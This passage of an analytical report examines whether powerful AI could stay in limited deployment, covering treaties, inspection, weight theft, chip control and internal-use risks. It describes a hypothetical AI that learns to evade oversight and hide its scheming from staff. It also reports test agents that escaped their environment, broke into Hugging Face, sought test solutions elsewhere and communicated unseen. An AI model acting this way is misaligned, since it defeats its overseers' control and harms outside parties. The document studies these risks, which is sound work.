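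Real companies also make this choice repeatedly. If A deploys this year and B responds by deploying in every later year, A gains 1 point once and then loses 2 points a year. A will therefore hold back if it values next year's points at least a third as much as this year's, which is a modest requirement. However, this assumes that B can still respond. If a year's head start with powerful AI were enough to leave B permanently behind, the prospect of later losses would not deter A.

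Competition law would be an obstacle to companies making such a deal openly, because it normally forbids rivals to agree to keep products off the market. A safety motive may not exempt them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. A binding agreement between companies would probably need a government to approve or impose it. That would solve the problem among companies in one country, but the same problem would remain between countries.

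### What three proposals would restrain

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The longer 2025 version of their paper includes a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than what was used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier example would be 500 times the limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Countries would also ban research that makes training much more efficient, and would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into a declared facility.

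This treaty would restrict building AI, but people could keep running models that already existed, and companies could keep selling them. If countries signed it before anyone had built powerful AI, there would be none to withhold. If they signed it afterwards, the owner might be free to sell its system to everyone, unless the system was superintelligent, because the treaty would ban countries from deploying superintelligence as well as developing it. Scher and colleagues accept that once someone has trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control its use too. They want to stop development before that point, partly because controls on use would be more invasive.

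A 2026 proposal would restrict both the development and the use of advanced AI. An international body would gather most of the world's advanced chips at a few sites, develop the AI there and monitor everything that passed between it and the outside world. At first, the body could use its AI only for narrow purposes, such as making the AI safer and improving defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Member countries would later get more computing time for approved uses, with quotas that took account of population and need. If anyone, including the body itself, broke the rules, a large minority of members, perhaps 30%, could vote to switch off the chips, and as a last resort a single country could attack a site.

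This proposal comes closest of the three to deliberately limited deployment. Powerful AI would exist, but it would have few users, and its owners would intend to widen access gradually. The proposal is also the hardest to set up, because the United States and China would have to hand over control of chips they now regard as a national advantage.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a combination of caps and licences in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would limit training to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's figure, and limit the speed at which an AI system can run to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. The speed limit applies to each system a company runs, not to its customers' combined use, so it would not cap the company's total deployment. At the earlier figure of 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per copy, half a million copies could work together as a single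 system before reaching the limit, and a company could run several such systems separately.

Aguirre's licences do restrain release. The developer of a highly capable, general and autonomous system would need approval of its safety plan before training. Before deployment, it would have to pass a harder test by providing evidence that the risk of major harm is below a set level and that people can always shut the system down. A developer that passed the first test but failed the second would have powerful AI that it couldn't legally deploy. Aguirre hopes to avoid this situation, since a developer that has spent heavily on a system will be under great pressure to use it, and somebody may steal it. He would also make developers of these systems liable for harm even when they weren't at fault, and hold grossly negligent executives personally liable.

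*Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*, also calls for strong restrictions on which open-weight models developers can release, because users can usually remove a model's safeguards once they have the weights.

### Checking a ban on training and a ban on use

Governments could ban large training runs, ban all use of powerful AI, or ban only its wide use. Inspectors would have to look for something different in each case.

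| | Ban on large training runs | Ban on any use | Ban on wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors look for | Thousands of linked chips working for weeks | Any cluster running the forbidden weights | Products and businesses that depend on the system |
| Hardware for a serious violation | A large data centre | About 16 H100s | Millions of H100s |
| Likely way to cheat | A secret state project | Small clusters in ordinary buildings | Presenting the AI's work as human work |

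A large training run is hard to hide because it needs many chips, a lot of power and fast connections. The MIRI draft suggests that intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Someone could hide a cluster at the draft's limit of 16 H100s, but could do very little forbidden training with it, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about two years.

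The same 16 chips are much more useful once training is finished. They have enough memory to hold the model from the earlier example and enough computing power to run up to 80 copies of it, although limited memory for users' sessions might reduce that number. They could do the work of 80 people, or of eight if each task took ten times as many tokens. An operator could put 100 of these clusters in 100 different buildings, since they wouldn't need to exchange data. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 per cluster, the chips would cost $50 million and do the work of up to 8,000 people.

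The MIRI draft uses this difference between training and inference. Inspectors could make operators connect their chips with slow cables, which would let the chips run a model but not train one. No equally simple method can distinguish a banned powerful model from a permitted weaker one. Inspectors would need to know which weights each chip was running, and perhaps what users were asking for. They could require operators to declare their work, then rerun some of it themselves to check that the results matched. According to the draft, it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. If AI advances far enough before countries agree, checking its use might become impossible.

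A ban on wide use doesn't require inspectors to find every copy, though. A hundred hidden clusters would break a ban on running powerful AI, but they wouldn't put it into wide use. If each cluster replaced 80 workers, an operator would need 1.25 million clusters, or 20 million H100s, to replace 100 million workers. The operator would also need customers, who have to hear about the service, pay for it and connect to it, and a regulator can look for it the same way.

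The weak point of such an agreement is that companies could hide their use of powerful AI. A consultancy could use it to write reports and credit them to its staff. If the firm had 40 employees and produced 10,000 reports a month, someone would notice, but a firm with 50,000 employees could hide a good deal of AI work. To detect this, regulators would have to compare what companies produce with how many people they employ and how much computing they buy. Tax authorities already do something similar to detect evasion, with mixed success.

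Better algorithms would make both training and use harder to police. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls about threefold a year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do training that takes about 3,900 today. This is why they would restrict research as well as hardware. A ban on wide use is less vulnerable to this problem because it can rely on evidence from customers, but more efficient inference would still let each hidden cluster do more work.

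### Laws that stop a sale but not development

Governments have long regulated the development and sale of medicines separately. A company can invent a drug and test it under supervision, but can't put it on general sale until a regulator approves it. No comparable approval system covers powerful AI, although several laws can keep a finished model from the public.

The European Union has the broadest power of this kind. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can require a developer to reduce a model's risks, restrict its sale in the EU, or withdraw it. The fine for refusing is up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a developer could keep improving a model it wasn't allowed to sell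 in the EU.

A 3% fine alone might not deter a company from deploying. If European customers brought in 20% of its sales, the company could pay the fine once and still keep most of that revenue. The Commission would have to rely on repeated fines, court action and the company's wish to stay on good terms with European governments. The Act also targets models that break its rules or pose serious risks, so the Commission couldn't use it to keep a compliant system off the market simply because the system was powerful.

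A regulator can stop deployment quickly. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. OpenAI kept developing its models and serving customers elsewhere.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI come close to separating development from wide deployment. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. In the United States, California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The federal government's limits on Mythos 5 suggest that it can act without a new law when it sees a security reason.

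A single jurisdiction can't prevent powerful AI from being widely used worldwide. The EU has about 450 million people and roughly a sixth of the world's economic output. If it banned a system that the United States and China allowed, most of the world economy could still adopt it, and European companies would complain that they were falling behind. To prevent wide deployment, bans would have to cover at least the United States and China, and they would do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

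### Objections to an agreement

Countries may sign an agreement and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, or they may never sign. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues argue that the two countries together have enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else by offering access to chips and threatening sanctions. Inspectors could also interview the few thousand or tens of thousands of people who have the skills for the banned research, and protect whistleblowers.

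This reply depends on both governments being very worried about superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues admit that the governments weren't worried enough in mid-2025. Full compliance also becomes less likely as more countries join an agreement. If ten countries each have a 95% chance of complying, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten comply is about 60%.

An agreement not to deploy powerful AI could survive a violation more easily than an agreement not to build it. Scher and colleagues fear that one secret superintelligence could kill everyone, so they can't accept even one violation. If one country started using powerful AI throughout its economy, the others would lose some trade and perhaps some security, but they could still choose not to deploy it themselves. They might not, because each year of faster growth in that country would increase what they give up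 by holding back.

Critics also point to the benefits that people would lose. Aguirre accepts that slower cures for diseases would be a real drawback, but argues that scientists can achieve most of what people want with narrower or less autonomous AI tools. He also argues that waiting is the safer mistake, because if the world waits until powerful AI is safe, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards", whereas a rushed system could destroy everything.

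"Almost everyone" is an overstatement if the wait is long. About 60 million people die each year, so more than a billion would die during a 20-year wait. Better medicine would have saved some of them, though not most. Limited deployment has an advantage here over a ban on building, since a government could let only medical researchers use the system. How much of the benefit this saves depends on whether a few thousand approved users can find the most valuable uses, and whether hospitals can apply the results without having the AI themselves.

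The third worry is that a government could abuse its powers under the MIRI treaty, which would let officials track chips, inspect data centres and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They would limit officials' authority to narrow purposes and have several countries share control.

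Their reply works for a ban on building but not for an agreement to withhold. If nobody builds the system, nobody can use it to dominate others, but if somebody builds it and the public can't use it, a small group has the advantage that Scher and colleagues fear. Aguirre's plan against concentrated power has the same problem, since its first step is to avoid building AI that is smarter than people. The proposal for joint control at least addresses the problem directly, by letting a minority of countries switch off the chips. This protects governments from each other but doesn't protect citizens if the governments agree among themselves.

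### Where governments stood in late 2026

In September 2026, after weeks of calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter regulation, the United States and China announced that they would hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for telling each other about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting would take place by November. ChinaTechNews (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, explained that the White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general because President Trump dislikes the usual term, while China's State Council still calls it AI.

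US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, a week before Trump and President Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen. He expected the countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the only part of the plan that concerns deployment. Better tests could help officials decide whether a model is safe to release, but sharing them doesn't commit either country to withholding a model that fails.

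The Straits Times also reported that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Companies in the two-company example have the same fear, that they will hold back while the other side deploys. Bessent likewise presented the talks as a way to reduce shared risks while the two countries kept competing.

Public campaigns have also focused on development rather than deployment. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The ban would apply even to a developer who built such a system and never deployed it.

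Scher and colleagues suggest approaching their treaty in stages, starting with measures that build trust and make each country's work more visible to the other. The US–China dialogue could become a first stage, though the next stage may take a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 but didn't agree to limit their missile launchers until 1972.

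## How long could limited deployment last?

Limited deployment would probably last years rather than decades if several companies or countries could build powerful AI. High costs and slow adoption might delay wide use by roughly 7 to 16 years, so a much longer delay would require people to keep restricting its use. That would be easier if a few governments controlled the chips needed for wide use, but their control would weaken as AI needed less computing power.

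### The odds of lasting until 2100

Deployment stays limited only if restraint holds every year. Suppose restraint begins in 2035 and has the same chance, p, of ending each year. The probability that it lasts the 65 years to 2100 is then (1 − p)⁶⁵.

| Yearly chance of ending | Lasts 10 years | Lasts to 2100 | Even chance of having ended after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 52% | 69 years |
| 2% | 82% | 27% | 34 years |
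| 5% | 60% | 3.6% | 14 years |
| 10% | 35% | 0.1% | 7 years |

If restraint has a 5% chance of ending each year, it has a 36% chance of lasting to 2100 if it begins in 2080, ten times the chance if it begins in 2035.

Restraint is also less likely to last when several separate threats could end it. Suppose a rival's release, a cheap copy, a theft and a change of mind each have an independent 2% chance of ending restraint in any year. Restraint would have a 27% chance of lasting to 2100 if it faced only one of these threats, but a 0.5% chance if it faced all four.

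### Rivals catch up

The leading AI developers don't stay far ahead for long. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, by an average of four months since January. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leading model if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scoring. Under a stricter test, which required a higher main score, the lag was six months. An analysis the previous October had found a lag of three months, so the gap may have widened slightly.

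The true gap is probably larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Closed developers also leave some of their best models unreleased, and Epoch AI could only compare models with enough public results. If a company had powerful AI six months ahead of its public model, a rival four months behind the public model would be ten months behind the powerful AI.

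Hacking is a useful case because Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 over its hacking skill. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, and found that it trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. Earlier open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months. CAISI, which tests AI for the US government, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

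The next version, GLM-5.3, may have come much closer. On 30 September, Ahmed (2026) reported Anthropic's claim in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. If Anthropic is right, its restrictions kept this level of ability out of public hands for less than six months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the claim needs independent support. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* provides some, reporting that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. But Epoch AI still put the model six to seven months behind the best closed models.

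Rivals might take longer to match a system that nobody can buy, because some of today's catching up relies on distillation, which requires answers from the stronger model. But even if rivals needed ten times Epoch AI's figure of four months, the delay would be just over three years.

A rival that catches up could also decide to hold back, but the more developers there are, the less likely it is that all of them will. If each has an independent 10% chance of deploying widely in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten.

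Some developers would also publish their weights, and governments have done little to stop them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. A voluntary White House scheme reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

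### Training gets cheaper

The number of possible rivals grows as training gets cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). That estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024), which gave an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months.

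The table shows how long it would take for a $500 million training run to cost $5 million, if chip prices stayed the same.

| Computation needed halves every | Yearly improvement | Time until the run costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 7.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 years |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 2.8 years |

Only a few companies can spend $500 million on one training run, but thousands can spend $5 million. An agreement that began with four or five companies would therefore have to cover a whole industry within about a decade.

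Small developers may benefit less than these averages suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and others found that most of the improvement since 2012 came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. A newcomer has to pay for experiments as well as the final training run, unless it already knows which methods work.

The leader could try to keep its methods secret, but these are hard to protect. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain, a valuable method may be short enough for a researcher to describe in conversation, and it also exists in code, documents and people's memories. They identified 44 ways methods could leak. The experts they consulted thought that routes through people, such as careless conversations, were highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. The main defence is to divide the work so that few people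 know all of it. The highest levels of security would require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, all of which would make research harder.

### Stolen and leaked weights

A rival could also steal the weights. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and AI company staff, for *Securing AI Model Weights*. To run a stolen model, a thief would need only hardware and the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts fit together), which the weights themselves might reveal. At least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly. RAND cites Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

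RAND defined five levels of security by the attackers that each could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in most of their routine operations |
| 5 | The same agencies when the target is a top priority |

Powerful AI would surely be a top priority. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, according to a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that relied partly on two people familiar with the matter. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says Reuters couldn't verify the report. Level 5 security for AI is still at an early stage. The first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, dates from May 2026.

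The size of the model file makes it somewhat harder to steal. The model in the earlier example has 10¹² weights and takes up about a terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. If the operator limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the same theft would take three months, which gives the security team time to notice. However, RAND warns that most long-running intrusions by the most capable hackers go undiscovered for years. A terabyte also fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so the operator has to guard against theft by its own staff as well.

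Theft doesn't always lead to wide deployment. A government that stole powerful AI for its own military or intelligence agencies would probably keep it secret, leaving two holders instead of one. Criminals or activists who stole it might publish it.

Sharing the weights with approved users makes a leak more likely. Suppose ten organisations each hold a copy and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% a year and 63% over a decade. Letting approved users send requests to a central copy instead can reduce this risk.

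### The holder changes its mind

Even without a rival or a theft, a company can end its own restrictions as soon as it considers its safeguards good enough. Anthropic lifted most of its limits on Mythos-level models within about two months, as did OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra. Both companies had always meant to release something, so these cases are weak evidence about a company that intends to hold back indefinitely.

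Governments also reverse their policies. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The United States will hold 16 presidential elections between 2035 and 2100. If each one had a 10% chance of bringing in a president who ended restraint, restraint would have a 19% chance of lasting through all of them.

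Limits on deployment are much easier to end than to restore. A government that banned powerful AI after ten years of wide use would have to take it away from companies that had reorganised around it.

### AI 2027: a fictional example

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which several of these pressures act together. They based its events on trends, interviews and their own forecasts, but the events are invented and are not evidence.

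In the story, an American company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In late 2025 it finishes Agent-1 and uses it internally to improve its algorithms 50% faster. In early 2026, competitors match OpenBrain's older public model, and one of them publishes its model's weights. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1.

The gap opens again in January 2027, when OpenBrain keeps the much more capable Agent-2 to itself. China steals the weights in February. By July, other American companies are selling systems almost as good, and OpenBrain releases a smaller, cheaper version of its newest model, Agent-3. It then keeps the next model internal. In the ending where companies and countries keep racing, the public is using an even more advanced system by 2028, and AI later kills nearly everyone.

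OpenBrain therefore keeps its most important advance from the public for about six months, and competition closes the gap. In the story, the gap could also widen because AI speeds up research. If AI made all of a company's research 50% faster, a four-month lead over a rival would grow to ten months in a year, measured at the rival's pace. A larger lead would let the company hold back for longer, but only until someone stole the weights or the company decided to sell.

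In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, OpenBrain has level 2 security in early 2026 and is working towards level 3. The Financial Times reported a similar level for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of the year. This similarity makes the scenario's theft more believable, but it doesn't show that the later events will happen.

### Control over chips

Wide use needs far more hardware than secret use, about 20 million H100s in the earlier example. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. A few governments could therefore limit how much AI the rest of the world runs, even if the weights had leaked. This is probably the best reason to think restraint could last, because it doesn't depend on keeping a secret.

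The advantage would still shrink. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power can train the same system once algorithms become ten times as efficient. That takes 2.2 years if the computation needed halves every eight months, and 1.4 to 3.9 years across Ho's range of 5 to 14 months. Countries cut off from advanced chips also have a strong reason to develop their own.

A leader might try to use its head start to block rivals completely. It could buy most of the available chips, or have its AI break into competitors' data centres and disable them. With a lead of only a few months, it would have to act quickly. It would also risk retaliation, and nuclear-armed governments would support some of its rivals.

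### Threats of sabotage

Governments might also restrain each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country's AI project seemed likely to give it dominance over the others, a rival could sabotage the project, for example with a cyberattack. Since every country would expect this, none would gain much by seeking dominance. The paper compares MAIM to nuclear deterrence and presents it as a description of the incentives that major powers may soon face, not as a call for attacks.

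The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have deterred each other from nuclear war for 77 years. A similar balance over AI could in principle last as long, but it would be harder to maintain because a missile launch is easier to recognise than a dangerous level of AI capability. A country could miss a rival's breakthrough, or attack a harmless project by mistake and start a war.

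MAIM is also meant to prevent bids for dominance, not ordinary commercial use. A government might plausibly threaten a secret military project, but few people would believe it would risk war because a rival's banks had started using AI. It might take that risk if it feared that faster growth would let the rival outspend it on weapons. The threat would then be serious, because wide use relies on large data centres, which are easy to find and can't be moved.

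### AI inspectors

Governments could use powerful AI to help keep it out of wide use. It could read data-centre records, compare chip sales with electricity use, and search for companies that hide their use of AI. At $5 an hour, an AI inspector working around the clock at each of 10,000 data centres would cost about $440 million a year, less than the training run in the earlier example. Companies might also be more willing to let in an AI inspector if it could examine confidential work and report only violations.

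The same technology would help people who wanted to cheat, since anyone with a stolen copy could ask it how to avoid detection. Governments would also need good reason to believe that the inspectors reported honestly and that nobody had tampered with them.

### Bostrom's case for central control

Limited deployment could last indefinitely under what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (2006) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the most important features of its territory. No rival could therefore release powerful AI against its wishes. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an AI, or even a set of shared rules with effective enforcement.

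In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gave a reason for wanting this much control. He compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials, a few angry people could destroy many cities.

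Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present conditions. Under those conditions, police can't reliably stop people before they act, no world authority can make every country cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that at least a few would cause mass destruction. Bostrom argued that stopping every such attempt could require both constant surveillance of everyone and effective global government. He didn't claim to know that the hypothesis was true.

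If powerful AI were a black ball, limited deployment would make up a larger share of the futures that avoid catastrophe. Suppose that out of 100 possible futures, 10 keep powerful AI restricted and stay safe. It spreads in the other 90, and 72 of those end in catastrophe. Limited deployment then accounts for 10 of the 28 futures without a catastrophe, or about 36%, but its overall chance is still only 10%. Bostrom's argument explains why people might need lasting restraint, but it isn't evidence that they will achieve it.

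Powerful AI also may not be a black ball. People could use it to repair software, detect new diseases and catch criminals. These defences might improve as fast as attacks do, in which case wide access would make the world safer.

Even a singleton might choose wide deployment. If it could watch every data centre and stop dangerous uses, it could keep deployment limited for a long time, but it would have much less reason to, because it could let people use the AI for everything else.

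A singleton also seems hard to establish. Rival governments would have to give up their independence, or one would have to defeat the others, and the attempt could itself cause a catastrophe. Once in place, a singleton would have no outside enemies, but its leaders could still die, quarrel or change policy, and nobody outside it could correct its mistakes.

### Whether the yearly chance rises or falls

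The chance that restraint ends probably won't stay the same for 65 years. It could fall as inspectors gain experience, courts enforce the rules and people get used to living without the AI. It could rise as training gets cheaper, more countries make advanced chips and people see more clearly what they are missing.

Whether the yearly chance of restraint ending rises or falls can matter more than where it starts. If that chance starts at 10% in 2035 and halves every decade, restraint has a 13% chance of lasting until 2100. If it starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point every five years, restraint has only a 0.8% chance of lasting that long.

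Our estimate of the yearly chance that restraint ends should also fall the longer restraint lasts, even if the true chance never changes. Suppose the true chance is 1%, 5% or 10%, and we consider each equally likely. Our estimate for the first year is the average, 5.3%. If restraint is still in place after 20 years, the probability that the true chance is 1% rises from 33% to 63%, because restraint would probably have ended by then if the chance were higher. Our estimate for the next year falls to about 3%. Uncertainty also raises the probability that restraint lasts until 2100 to about 19%, compared with 2.8% if we were certain the yearly chance was 5.3%. Nearly all of that 19% comes from the possibility that the true chance is 1%.

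One company acting alone is unlikely to keep the yearly chance that low, because its rivals are months behind and the cost of matching its system falls every year. Governments that jointly controlled advanced chips would be more likely to succeed, but they would have to tighten their limits as AI became more efficient. If the computation needed to run powerful AI halved every eight months, a fixed limit on chips that allowed AI to replace 100,000 workers in 2035 would allow it to replace about 100 million by late 2041.

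## Would limited deployment prevent a catastrophe?

Limited deployment would make some catastrophes less likely, mainly those caused by members of the public misusing powerful AI or by the failure of AI that society depends on. It would do much less to reduce dangers inside the organisation that holds the system, and it could help a small group seize power. Whether it lowers the total risk depends on who keeps access and who can check what they do with it.

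### Why fewer users could mean less risk

Suppose one person in a million would use powerful AI to try to kill a great many people. If 100 million people had access, about 100 would try, and safeguards that blocked 99% of attempts would still let about one through. If the only users were 500 employees, the chance that any of them would try would be about 0.05%. This assumes that employees are no more dangerous than anyone else and that nobody steals the model's weights.

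Wide use also creates dependence. If banks, hospitals and power companies all ran the same model, they would share its faults, and a fault that appeared only in rare conditions could disrupt all of them at once. The people who used to do the work might have left years earlier, whereas a society that had never handed the work over could carry on without the AI.

Limited deployment gives the developer more time to find faults and everyone else more time to prepare. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this case for Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. According to the essay, competitors and eventually open-weight models are likely to catch up, so the restriction is valuable because it gives defenders a head start.

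A developer can also withdraw a system more easily if few people use it. It can switch off an internal tool in an afternoon, but hospitals that relied on the same tool would need months of warning, and published weights cannot be recalled. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* includes an invented scenario in which a company publishes the weights of a capable agent in late 2027. Within months, others have removed its protections, and criminals are using altered copies to extort money from shops and local governments. Governments then ban the publication of such models, but the existing copies stay in circulation. The Centre also credits open-weight models with preventing the concentration of power, so even in its view a ban has a drawback.

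### Dangers before release

These advantages all concern what happens after release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that much of the danger comes earlier. A powerful AI could harm the public before release if thieves stole its weights, employees misused it, or it pursued goals its developers never intended, even during training. Testing it shortly before release would be too late to prevent these harms.

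METR adds that training is harder to undo than deployment. A company can end the danger from public access by withdrawing the model, and the danger from internal use by telling staff to stop using it. But the weights still exist, and someone could steal them. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, and to secure their existing weights before training a more powerful model. It also calls for companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and protect whistleblowers. It supports testing before release, but doesn't think that is enough.

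Even a developer determined not to deploy a system might fail to prevent its deployment. In *ARCHES*, Critch and Krueger discuss "prepotent" AI, which would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and which people couldn't stop once it was running. One danger they list is involuntary deployment, in which a misaligned system of this kind goes into operation without its developers choosing to deploy it, for example because of an accident or an intruder.

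### How internal use could go wrong

Stix and colleagues, who forecast that companies will keep their best systems to themselves, also describe how this could end badly. Their argument starts with AI research. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so the company has good reason to use its best system to build the next one.

This could greatly speed up progress. In an example by Stix and colleagues, better algorithms currently make training three times as efficient each year, and AI systems doing research raise that to nine times. After two years, the company's methods would be 81 times as efficient as at the start, a gain that would have taken four years at the old rate. The ninefold rate is an assumption, but at that rate a company could quickly move ahead of what outsiders expect.

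The company would also replace each system as soon as it had a better one, leaving less time to test each one. Internal systems may have weaker safeguards, too. Researchers sometimes use "helpful-only" models, which developers haven't trained to refuse harmful requests, and a company has less commercial reason to make a tool safe if no customer will see it. An internal system might also have permission to change the code that trains its successors or the code that monitors it.

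Outsiders would find it hard to notice any of this. They can test a public product, but not one that stays inside the company. If progress came mostly from better software, they wouldn't see new data centres going up either.

Stix and colleagues describe two possible disasters. In one, the company loses control of its AI. Suppose the company tells a system to improve AI research, and the system first cuts the cost of training to a third. The company then gives it more computing power and freedom. Ethics reviews and legal checks slow the system down, so it produces better results whenever it gets around one, and training rewards those results. The system could gradually learn to evade oversight and hide this from staff, which researchers call scheming. By the time anyone noticed, millions of copies might be running across the company and its partners.

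In the other disaster, the AI does what it is told, but the people who control it gain too much power. A company with a huge AI workforce could outcompete ordinary businesses in almost any industry it entered. Governments might come to depend on its advice, and regulators working at human speed would struggle to keep up.

Several steps in this argument could fail. AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, so a shortage of chips could hold it back however many automated researchers a company has. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global problems, accepts in *Extreme power concentration* that the feedback from automated research may be weak, in which case no developer would get far ahead. The evidence of scheming that Stix and colleagues cited in 2025 came from controlled experiments, and they described some of the scheming as incompetent. They also acknowledged that they knew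 little about what companies do internally.

The argument isn't a case for wide deployment either, because a company that sells its best system to everyone can still use it for research and lose control of it. Limited deployment increases the risk mainly because customers, academics and rivals who might have found the system's faults have no access to it, and because the rest of society has no comparable AI to defend itself. A developer could partly make up for the lost scrutiny by letting independent inspectors examine the system, without selling it to anyone.

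### Test systems that reached other companies

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, which carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products because it expected the agents to stay inside an isolated test environment.

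The agents downloaded source code and other private data from Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that they also searched Modal, a cloud computing platform, for solutions to their test. The agents also got into a cluster of OpenAI's own computers and exposed some of the company's internal data to the public internet.

OpenAI had some warning, because an internal team noticed in late May that agents had reached the internet. The company cut off that access, but agents kept reaching the internet during June. In early July their activity caused an outage, and the managers who dealt with it didn't know the agents had been communicating with each other. OpenAI later admitted it could have responded sooner.

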